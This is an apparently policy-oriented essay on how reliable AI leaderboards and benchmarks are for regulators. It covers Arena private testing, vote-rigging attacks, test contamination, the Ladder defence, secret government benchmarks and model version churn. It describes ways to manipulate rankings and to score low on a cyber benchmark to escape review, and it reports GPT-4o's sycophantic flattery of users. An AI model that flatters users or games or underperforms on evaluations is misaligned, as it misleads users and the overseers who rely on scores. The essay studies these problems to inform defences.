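LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes six of that paper's claims. Some of its corrections are fair, but others do not refute the main criticism.

LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the data and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The two figures cover different sets of models. The published study gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

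LMArena also rejected the claim that private testing could add 100 points or more to a score, pointing out that this number came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores. This is a good objection, and the study is also inconsistent, since it reports about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. The formula above gives about 14 points for 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, so LMArena's figure is believable, but a developer with one entry still does not get that advantage.

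LMArena replied that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error and so did not really differ. That is true, but selective reporting works by choosing among scores that differ only by chance. LMArena added that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This holds if the goal is to please Arena's voters, but a regulator interested in medical safety has a different goal.

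LMArena disputed two claims about fairness. It denied favouring large laboratories and said any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also denied having an unstated policy, since LMSYS (2024) had published rules for testing unreleased models anonymously and sharing the results privately with the developer. However, it promised to say explicitly that every developer may test several variants. Private testing was therefore public knowledge, but developers could reasonably have missed that they were allowed 27 attempts.

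LMArena was right that the ArenaHard experiment did not measure a gain on Arena itself, because it used an AI judge and a fixed set of questions. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings agree closely with Arena's, but that agreement across existing models does not guarantee that training on Arena data would raise a model equally on both. LMArena also explained that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. That is reasonable for a free service, but it also gives the leading developers more data.

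LMArena first responded publicly that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison was disappointed because this did not address developers choosing the best of dozens of scores and hiding the rest. He also thought the hidden scores would help the public judge how well each developer was doing. Pre-release testing was common by then, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 such tests alongside about 400 public models.

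Arena has since adopted some of the study's five recommendations, as the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* show.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Private results go only to the developer |
| Set a public limit on private variants | No fixed limit, only Arena's capacity |
| Remove proprietary, open-weight and open-source models at equal rates | No such requirement |
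| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances, with exceptions for accuracy and user experience |
| List every removed model | A public list of retired models |

Since September 2025, Arena has also labelled scores from private tests "preliminary" until the released model collects enough new votes. It had first promised this label only for developers that tested more than 10 models in parallel, and had set the requirement at 2,000 new votes. The final rule covers every privately tested model but doesn't specify how many votes are enough. Arena has become more open about its methods, but it still allows unlimited private tests and unpublished results, which let developers select their best scores.

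### Manipulating votes and entries

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a paper by researchers from Google and several universities, found that hiding models' names gives Arena only weak protection against dishonest voters. A simple classifier could recognise a chosen model's replies with more than 95% accuracy, so a dishonest voter could identify that model and vote for it. In simulations based on past votes, moving a leading model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 dishonest votes, and lifting the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Casting that many votes would have required about 206,000 prompts, because the chosen model appears in few of Arena's comparisons.

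The researchers told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. They expressed the cost of an attack as

cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of the classifier

Without any defences, an attacker would need only one account and each action would cost almost nothing, so the main expense would be about $440 for the classifier. Arena already had bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote, and it was adding logins and more automated bot checks. Such measures raise the cost of accounts and actions. For example, if each account could send only 100 prompts, the attack on first place would need 2,060 accounts. Arena said at the time that it knew of no real attempt to manipulate its rankings.

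The researchers also tested a defence in which Arena publishes slightly altered scores. Dishonest voters can disguise themselves by following the public ranking whenever their chosen model is absent, but copying the altered scores would expose them. More alteration would catch more of these voters but make the leaderboard less accurate.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that can raise a model's rank through votes on other models. Arena calculates all the models' ratings together, so a vote between two models can slightly change the rating of a third. In the paper's simulations, hundreds of dishonest votes were enough to improve a model's rank. With 20,000 votes and perfect knowledge of the models' identities, the model rose about 10 places, compared with 4 when the attacker voted only in that model's own battles.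 Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past records reduced the gain, but the model still rose 6 or 7 places under the strictest filter.

In July 2025, Arena strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and its detection of prompts that try to reveal a model's identity. In September it added a filter that removes votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. The simulations do not show how well an attack would work against all these measures together.

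These attacks exploit a general property of the ranking method. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry method behaves like the Borda count, an election rule that gives candidates a point for each rival a voter places below them. Under this rule, adding a candidate with no chance of winning can change the winner. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. A wins by 3 points to 2. Now add C, which everybody considers worse than B. The first three voters rank the candidates A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A now has 6 points and B has 7, so B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

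Fleisig and colleagues tested three kinds of manipulation on a public Arena dataset of about 100,000 votes and 55 models. Dishonest voting raised models by up to 20 places. Adding copies of other models raised them by up to 15, as did asking many questions of a kind that suited the chosen model. Combining added models with favourable questions raised them by up to 45. Most gains were much smaller, and even the combined method moved only nine models by more than 10 places. The voting and question attacks could add up to 10,000 votes, a tenth of the dataset, although 2,000 were sometimes enough to gain two or three places.

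The researchers did not try any of this on the live site. They found that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard, so Arena's main text ranking, with more than 5 million votes, is much harder to manipulate than their dataset. Specialist rankings are easier to manipulate because they have fewer votes. A ranking narrow enough to be relevant to regulating the insurer's chatbot, such as Arena's medicine and healthcare category, is therefore likely to be among the easier ones to manipulate.

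Ranks can shift this way even if everyone is honest. In the same dataset, adding or removing one developer's family of models moved some unrelated models by up to four places relative to each other. A law that applied only to the ten highest-ranked models could therefore cover or exempt a product because of what its competitors entered.

The simplest defence against added models is to stop anyone from submitting many similar ones at once. Fleisig and colleagues also tried giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. This resembles a rule used in elections in Nauru, where a first place earns 1 point, a second place 1/2 and a third place 1/3. Political scientists found that tactical nominations worked in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary Borda count for some elections, but were far less effective in Nauru. On the Arena data, partly adopting the Nauru rule cut the largest gain from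 added models from 15 places to 8 but raised the average gain slightly, from 2.7 to 2.8. Adopting the rule fully raised the average gain considerably.

Questions that favour one model are harder to deal with than dishonest votes, because every vote on them may be honest. The researchers suggest grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of one kind counts for less. The operator then has to decide what counts as a group. To counter dishonest voting, they recommend verified logins and checks for people whose votes always help the same model. An attacker who spreads the votes across many people could still escape notice.

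### Defences that need legal power

Arena could address much of this without government help. It could publish every private score as a condition of entry, limit the number of variants, or rank released models on new votes alone. It could also report how many variants each developer had tested, so that readers could correct for selection. None of these measures is technically difficult. The obstacle is commercial, because Arena earns money from the developers it ranks, and a developer that disliked the rules could take its models elsewhere.

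Developers can also choose which leaderboard results to advertise. If a company tests its models on three sites and advertises only the best result, the advertisement will be misleading even if each site's operator has published everything it knows. Only a rule that binds the developer wherever it tests can deal with this, such as a law requiring developers to publish every result from outside tests of a product, including results for variants they never released.

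Such a law might discourage testing. A developer that expects every poor score to become public may submit fewer drafts for testing, including safety testing. The public would then lose some of its chance to influence models before release, which LMArena claims is a benefit of pre-release tests. The law would also have to define what counts as a test, since developers run many evaluations while building a model. A narrower law would probably work better, requiring any developer that quotes a leaderboard result to customers or a regulator to disclose how many variants it had tested and how they scored. The regulator could receive the full results in confidence and check whether the quoted score was typical.

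Operators also cannot fully prevent vote manipulation. The researchers who worked with Arena on its defences accept that an attacker with enough money could hire many people to cast votes and avoid detection. An operator can delete suspicious votes and make attacks more expensive, but it cannot demand payment records to find out who funded an attack. A regulator or court with investigative powers could, and a possible fine would deter an established company more than losing a few places in the ranking.

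Legal powers are less helpful against training towards the test. An inspector could demand training records and find Arena conversations in them, but Arena shares such data with developers to help them improve their models, so the inspector would still have to show that the training had raised the score without improving the product. Fleisig and colleagues mention a technical alternative called tune-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every model the same test preparation before scoring it, so that developers gain less from their own preparation. The evaluator needs access to the model's parameters or to a training service, which an ordinary leaderboard may not have. A more common approach is to score models on questions that developers have never seen.

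## Whether test questions should be secret

Many operators keep a held-out set of test questions secret so that developers cannot train models on them. But outsiders can't read the questions either. If the insurer's chatbot fails a secret medical test, the insurer cannot find out whether the chatbot gave dangerous advice or the answer key was wrong, and its members have to take the result on trust. This matters little if customers are free to ignore the score, but if a regulator uses it to take the chatbot off the market, the firm will want to see the evidence and a court may insist on it.

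### How test questions get into training data

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare contamination to a student seeing the questions before an exam. Contamination often happens by accident, because developers train models on text collected from the web, where a popular benchmark appears in its original files, in papers that print sample questions and in forum posts that discuss the answers. A developer can filter out the original files and still miss a translation or a paraphrase. Unpublished questions can also leak through the developer's server logs.

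Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 200 of them were in a model's training data. The model answers all 200 correctly and gets 80% of the others right. It scores 84%, but it would score only 80% on questions it had never seen.

A developer can look for contamination by searching its training data for long runs of words from the test, but this misses paraphrases. Outsiders rarely have access to that data. They can give the model the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word, but a model may have learned an answer without being able to recite the question. A more general method is to write new questions that match the old ones in topic and difficulty, and compare the scores. In the example, the model would score about 84% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones. With 500 new questions, the standard error of that difference is about 2.1 points, so a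 gap of 4 points would just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap could also arise because the new questions are harder.

Contamination is therefore easier to prevent than to prove, which is the main argument for secrecy. Isaac and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that contracts and a practice of not logging prompts have long kept outside testers' questions confidential. However, testers usually cannot verify this.

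### How a secret test leaks through its scores

Repeated scoring gradually reveals the answers, even if no developer reads the questions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem on Kaggle, a site that runs machine-learning competitions. Competitors submit a list of answers, see their score on a public leaderboard, and try again.

Suppose a secret test consists of 4,000 patient descriptions, each with a hidden yes-or-no answer to whether the patient needs emergency care. Someone who knows no medicine fills in 1,000 answer sheets by flipping a coin and submits them all. Each sheet gets about 50% right, typically 0.8 points above or below. The cheater keeps the 500 or so sheets that scored above 50%. These average 50.6%, so each contains a tiny amount of information about the hidden answers.

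The cheater then makes a final sheet by taking the majority vote of those 500 on each patient. The small advantages add up, and the final sheet gets about 61% right. On new patients it would still get 50%, since the cheater has learned nothing about medicine.

This works much better than submitting many answer sheets and publishing only the luckiest, the kind of selection Singh and colleagues found on Arena.

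| Random sheets submitted | Score of the luckiest sheet | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 61% |
| 4,000 | 53% | 71% |

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish less. Their Ladder rule changes a competitor's score on the leaderboard only if a new submission beats that competitor's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of that margin. With a margin of 1 point and a previous best of 84%, a submission that scores 84.6% leaves the displayed score at 84%, while one that scores 85.3% appears as 85%.

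The rule works because it limits how many times a score can rise. With a margin of 1 point, a score can rise at most 100 times, however many sheets the competitor submits. All the other submissions get the same reply, from which a cheater learns almost nothing. Blum and Hardt's proof counts every possible sequence of replies and shows that there are too few for a competitor to fit the hidden answers closely.

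If k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden questions, then, leaving out constant factors, the largest error in the displayed score is

- at least √(k/n) under the attack, if the leaderboard publishes nearly exact scores
- at most (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) under the Ladder rule, whatever the competitor does
- at least √(log k/n) in the worst case under any rule.

With 4,000 questions, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 but the Ladder's limit by only about 1.1. A gap remains between the Ladder's guarantee and the best any rule could achieve, and Blum and Hardt left closing it as an open problem.

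They also designed a version that sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new answers and the previous best. In the coin-flipping example, that margin would be about 1.1 points. Only a handful of the 1,000 sheets would change the displayed score, and the cheater would end with at most about 53%.

The attack is a worst case. Blum and Hardt reran a real Kaggle competition, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method. That competition had shown little overfitting, or tuning to the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt suggest that competitors are in effect already following the Ladder rule if they use the score only to check whether their latest attempt is clearly better.

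Developers of chatbots also submit far fewer entries than the cheater in the example. Singh and colleagues traced 27 variants to Meta. With that many random sheets, the majority vote would gain less than 2 points on a test of 4,000 questions and about 8 points on a test of 200. A specialist medical test is likely to be closer to 200 questions, since doctors have to write and check every case.

A competitor can partly defeat the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of hidden questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest applying the rule to each rank on the leaderboard instead of to each competitor, which makes extra accounts useless. A regulator could more simply require firms to register under their legal names.

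A more serious problem for regulators is that the Ladder never shows a decline, because it tracks the best submission so far. If an update made the insurer's chatbot worse at recognising emergencies, the leaderboard would still show the old, higher score. A leaderboard operator could avoid this by applying the Ladder only to the public table and giving the regulator every exact score in confidence.

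### A simulated market with private tests

Keeping test questions private should bring scores closer to what users experience, because developers can no longer train on the questions. Nobody has been able to check this in the real market, because it isn't possible there to hold a set of benchmarks fixed and change only their secrecy. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in a simulation.

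The simulated market has six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, news media, four types of funder and 51 segments of consumers. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing about a month. In the main version, language models decide how the developers, the regulator and the funders act, while fixed rules control the consumers and the media. A second version uses fixed rules for everyone.

Each developer's model has a level for each of six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. A benchmark score is a weighted average of the levels plus some random error. Developers do not know the exact weights, but infer them from their scores and invest accordingly. Consumers may choose a model because of its score, but their satisfaction depends on how well it does what they need. The researchers measured the gap between each benchmark's published score and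 the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs best match that benchmark.

The researchers make a test private by delaying its results by three rounds, adding random error, and changing its weights slightly. The new weights represent several real differences between public and private tests, including contamination of the public test.

When all 13 benchmarks went from public to private, the gap narrowed on 10 and widened on three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap widened on the same three in all 10 runs with language models. In the version with fixed rules, it widened on those three and a fourth.

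The clinical test shows why. It gives most of its weight to knowledge, but developers in the simulation have invested more in reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole reward it. In a simplified example, a model scores 50 on knowledge and 70 on reasoning. It gets 57 on a public test that weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35, but 61 on a private test that weights them at 0.45 and 0.55. The model is equally useful to patients in both cases, so the private score overstates its usefulness by 4 points more than the public score does.

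Much of this result follows from how the simulation defines a private test. When the researchers changed only the reporting and kept the weights the same, each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, with no consistent pattern. In the version with fixed rules, over 90% of the change came from the new weights and very little from developers investing differently. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. When the simulation began with a test of specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the runs with fixed rules.

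Dave and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for others to test and state that the simulation does not predict how any real market will behave. They also say it is unclear whether the effect would occur where an agency like the FDA controls which products go on sale. Still, they point out that keeping questions secret can make the score more misleading if the private questions test a different mix of skills from the public ones. An operator could easily prevent most of this by writing one large pool of questions and splitting it at random.

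### Fair notice, appeals and reasons

Secrecy becomes a legal problem when a regulator acts on a score. Legal systems differ, but a firm facing a government penalty can generally expect to know the rule in advance, answer the evidence against it and receive reasons for the decision. A regulator can meet much of this expectation without publishing questions still in use. Learner drivers, for example, know which topics the theory test covers and what mark they need, but not which questions they will get.

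The right to respond to the evidence is the hardest to reconcile with secrecy. Suppose the insurer's chatbot needs 90% on a test of 200 questions and gets 178 right, or 89%. If three of its correct answers were marked wrong because of errors in the answer key, its true result is 181, or 90.5%, and it should have passed. The insurer can discover this only by seeing the questions. The regulator could show the 22 questions marked wrong to the insurer's medical experts in confidence and then retire them, but each appeal would use up part of the test.

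The US government's review of frontier models, the most capable AI models, keeps the rules secret as well as the questions. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

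There are good reasons to keep this benchmark secret. The White House has argued that national-security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar. Questions about breaking into computer systems might also help an attacker. Developers have an unusual incentive to score low, because a low-scoring model escapes the review. A developer that had the questions could train its model to fail them, and one that knew the exact threshold could aim for a score just below it.

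These arguments for secrecy do not apply to the testing procedure. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but declined to publish it.

Some firms knew much more about the White House's AI framework than others. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the government feedback on a draft. A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the contents, citing sources briefed on meetings at the White House. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Companies that the White House had not invited to its meetings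 still did not know what the framework contained, so smaller developers could not easily tell whether it applied to them.

On 7 August, the non-profit organisation Protect Democracy requested the complete framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law on access to government records (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). It sued on 1 September after receiving no documents. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) says it wants the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for giving anyone early access, but not the classified benchmark or the threshold.

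Protect Democracy argues that undisclosed rules block the usual ways of holding officials to account. Companies cannot know what the government expects of them, and those that fail to become trusted partners cannot find out why. Courts cannot review an action they cannot identify, and Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen.

The lawsuit has so far produced very little information. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, showed in September that the White House science office had first released 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. After the parties agreed on a narrower request, the government found 30 records, and on 30 October it refused to release any of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

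Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of the withheld records. The framework is seven pages long. Another 28 records tell AI laboratories which trusted partners may use a model before release. The government withheld the framework on grounds including national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of presidential and legal advice. These grounds are somewhat hard to reconcile with the White House's acknowledgement in August, according to the complaint, that the framework was not classified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the refusal is lawful.

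Firms have reason to doubt that they can safely refuse to take part in the framework, which weakens the possible defence that a voluntary framework doesn't need the protections that come with a penalty. By its terms, the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export-control powers in a way that led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide within ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

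Critics also object to the lack of outside checks on the benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in a proposal that the same officials set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, so no independent expert can catch their errors. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute likewise said the public cannot judge whether the benchmarks are good or even relevant. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right have asked the White House to release the framework.

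A leaderboard operator with private questions usually publishes its topics, scoring method and results, so it keeps little secret besides the questions. A regulator that adopted such a leaderboard would also need to publish the pass mark and the appeals procedure.

### Compromises between secrecy and openness

Operators can combine several methods that protect questions while letting others check part of the test.

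| Method | What it protects or proves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshed questions | Leaked questions gradually drop out of the test | Old and new scores may not be comparable |
| Publication after retirement | Outsiders can check old questions and answers | Errors come to light late |
| Public sample beside a private set | Firms can see the style, difficulty and marking | The sample may not match the private set |
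| Independent custodian | Neither the firm nor the regulator controls the questions | Everyone has to trust the custodian |
| Cryptographic commitment | The operator cannot secretly change the test | The questions may still be poor or leaked |
| Double-blind testing | The developer never sees the questions, nor the tester the model's parameters | The developer cannot see its mistakes |

Regularly replacing test questions works well with publishing the old ones. Suppose an operator randomly picks 100 of its 500 questions every three months, replaces them, and publishes the ones it removed. After 15 months, about a third of the original questions will still be in the test. The operator can use the 400 questions that stay each time to check whether a drop in scores comes from the models or from harder new questions. Outsiders can use the published questions to estimate the quality of the secret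 ones. If doctors find errors in 5 of the 100 published questions, the error rate in the whole test is probably between about 2% and 11%. Published questions are no longer useful for scoring, because developers can train on them.

A public sample of questions gives firms some notice before the first test. It also helps detect contamination, because a model that does much better on the sample than on the private questions has probably trained on the sample or on something similar. This check is reliable only if the operator randomly splits one pool of questions into the public and private sets. Otherwise, the gap in scores may arise because the two sets test different mixes of skills, as in the simulation.

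A custodian is an outside body that stores the questions and runs the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already does this for face-recognition software, using images it keeps from the developers. The proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists would use federally funded research centres as independent assessors for the US framework. A custodian could examine a disputed question without giving it to the firm. It needs to be independent of the developers it tests. Such independence was at issue in the dispute over OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

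Cryptographic commitment lets outsiders check whether an operator changed the questions or the pass mark after seeing the results. Before testing, the operator runs a file containing both through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing a single letter in the file would produce a different string, and finding another file with the same string is practically impossible. When the operator later publishes the file, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the strings match.

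The operator should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess a short secret, such as a pass mark between 1 and 100, by hashing every possibility. The operator can also hash each question separately and combine the hashes into one string. This lets the operator show a firm a single disputed question and prove that it was in the test without revealing the others.

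Double-blind testing addresses the problem that questions normally pass through the developer's servers. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a proprietary frontier-class model. It ran inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that keeps data encrypted and isolated even from the machine's owner. The enclave also produces cryptographic evidence of what software it is running, which each side can check before releasing its secrets. The tester then sends in encrypted questions, the developer sends in the encrypted model, and only results that both sides have approved come out.

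OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, worked with two organisations to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, used unreleased questions from the benchmark group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The testers could not see the model's parameters, and Google could not see the questions or the replies. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had rehearsed the method in 2024, but only with an old public model and public questions.

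The pilot shows that the method can work with real secrets. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small model from an older generation, and the enclave ran on Google's own cloud. A sceptical regulator would probably want hardware that the developer does not operate, although it would still have to trust the chipmaker.

An enclave also doesn't prevent leaks through repeated scoring. A developer that submits hundreds of versions and sees an exact score each time can still learn about the hidden answers, so the tester needs the Ladder rule or a limit on attempts. Results are also even harder to contest because the developer never sees the replies. If the insurer's chatbot failed such a test, someone would have to take the disputed questions out of the enclave and show them to the insurer's experts.

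For the insurer's chatbot, a regulator could publish the topics, the pass mark and a random sample of questions, and leave the rest with a custodian that publishes a hash of them before each test. It could reserve double-blind testing for cases where a leak would do the most damage. This would meet most of the fairness requirements, but it would use up questions quickly. With the figures above, the operator would need 100 new questions every three months and another 22 after each appeal, and would have to pay doctors to write and check them.

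## Which version of the model a score describes

Even a fair and well-guarded test measures a chatbot only as it was on the day of the test. Suppose the insurer's chatbot scores 91% in March. By June, the developer has updated the underlying model, the insurer has added a filter, and the leaderboard's operator has replaced 100 of the 500 questions. If the chatbot now scores 88%, the regulator cannot tell from the scores whether the model got worse, the filter blocked good answers or the new questions were harder. This problem is version churn, meaning frequent change in the model, the product around it or the test.

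### Model, product and test

A score describes only one combination of model, product and test, each of which can change without the others. The model is a set of trained parameters. The product adds standing instructions, tools, filters, a memory of earlier conversations, and settings such as how long the model may reason before it answers. The test consists of the questions, the software that puts them to the model, and the rules for marking the replies.

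A score can depend as much on the software around a model as on the model itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The test consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's earlier reasoning and compressing long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. Both scores are legitimate, since the first compares models on equal terms and the second shows what a customer can build with OpenAI's tools. ARC Prize now publishes both and labels them.

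Comparing two models' scores is misleading when the models were run with different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The proper comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage.

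A model's name does not identify exactly which version somebody tested. According to the notes to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company ran its tests in a research environment or through its programming interface, where replies may differ slightly from those in ChatGPT. The notes add that ordinary ChatGPT conversations use a slightly different version of GPT-5.6 Sol from the one OpenAI offers elsewhere. Server faults can also affect a score. In July 2025, Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on 48 hard mathematics problems. Connection errors affected eight of them, and such errors generally counted as wrong answers, according to the organization's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

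A score therefore describes the insurer's chatbot only if someone tests the chatbot with its instructions, documents and filters in place, and tests it again when the insurer changes them.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Its launch statement, which Willison reproduced, quoted an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". This customised model held second place on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* noted that it was not the one Meta had made available. On 8 April, Arena complained about this, released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles and promised to add the public version, according to the statement Willison quoted. In those battles, the experimental model consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4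 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported. By about 11 April, the public version ranked 32nd on Arena, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

The leaderboard did expose the problem within about six days of the release, but only after people had asked questions. People could detect it without statistics, because the word "experimental" appeared in both the launch statement and the model's name on Arena. A regulator could have avoided the confusion by ignoring any score until the operator had tested the released version. It is easy to check that the tested and released versions match if the model is open-weight, since the operator can publish a hash of the files it tested and anyone can compare it with the files Meta offers for download. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the operator sees only a name and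 has to trust that customers get the same model.

Another leaderboard might also have raised doubts. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 that Epoch AI was tracking when it came out, on an index that combines many benchmarks. That is well below its second place with voters, but the gap could not have proved that Meta had entered a different version, because a model can be better at pleasing voters than at solving problems.

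### The GPT-4o update

Later that month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that people were already using in ChatGPT. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it gave users pleasing answers even when these were bad for them. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

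OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The model did well on the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

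In less than a week, then, the name GPT-4o had covered the old model, the new model, and the new model with different instructions.

Arena would probably not have caught this failure. OpenAI's trial users had liked the new model, so Arena's voters might have too, and the update could even have raised the score. Pooling old and new votes would also hide much of any decline. If a model had 20,000 votes and an unannounced update made it 50 points worse, 2,000 new votes would lower its score by only about 5 points. Mathematics or programming benchmarks would have been no better, since they do not test for sycophancy.

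An operator could have detected the sycophancy by describing bad plans to the old and new versions and counting how often each approved. Such a test takes hours, so if the operator had run it on the Thursday, it could have warned the public roughly three days before OpenAI acted. But OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, so the operator would have had to run the test every day. It would also have needed access to the version inside ChatGPT. A test using new accounts might have understated the problem, because OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse.

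The operator would also have had to anticipate sycophancy. Users can complain about a failure that nobody predicted, and OpenAI found this one partly through user feedback. After the rollback, it promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to announce even subtle updates. Such a test may prevent a repeat of this failure, but a regulator would still need complaints to learn about failures that nobody expected.

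### Corrections, retirement and saturation

A model's score can also change when the model and the product stay the same. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which included 1,324 difficult mathematics problems. The marking software looked for one exact sentence containing the final answer. If a model put the answer in a box or introduced it with different words, the software marked it wrong. It also treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different answers.

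Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company replaced the marking software and rescored all 3,751 models. The average model gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, and those for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled. Some models rose 200 places or more in the overall table, although the top four stayed the same. The faulty scores had been accumulating for about eight months, since June 2024.

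A regulator acting on those scores might have penalised a developer for how its model formatted answers. Bad formatting can be a real fault if another program has to read the answer, as in a hospital's ordering system, but Hugging Face was trying to measure mathematical ability.

An earlier break in the leaderboard's results came in 2024, when Hugging Face introduced harder tests. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that some models moved by as many as 59 places. Hugging Face now lists the leaderboard among its archived projects. A regulator that had relied on it since it started in 2023 would have had to deal with new tests, then a large correction, and finally the end of the leaderboard.

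SWE-bench Verified shows why operators and developers retire tests. OpenAI published this set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects in 2024, after experts had removed faulty tasks from an older set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. Engineers had examined 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests used to check solutions rejected correct ones because they required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name.

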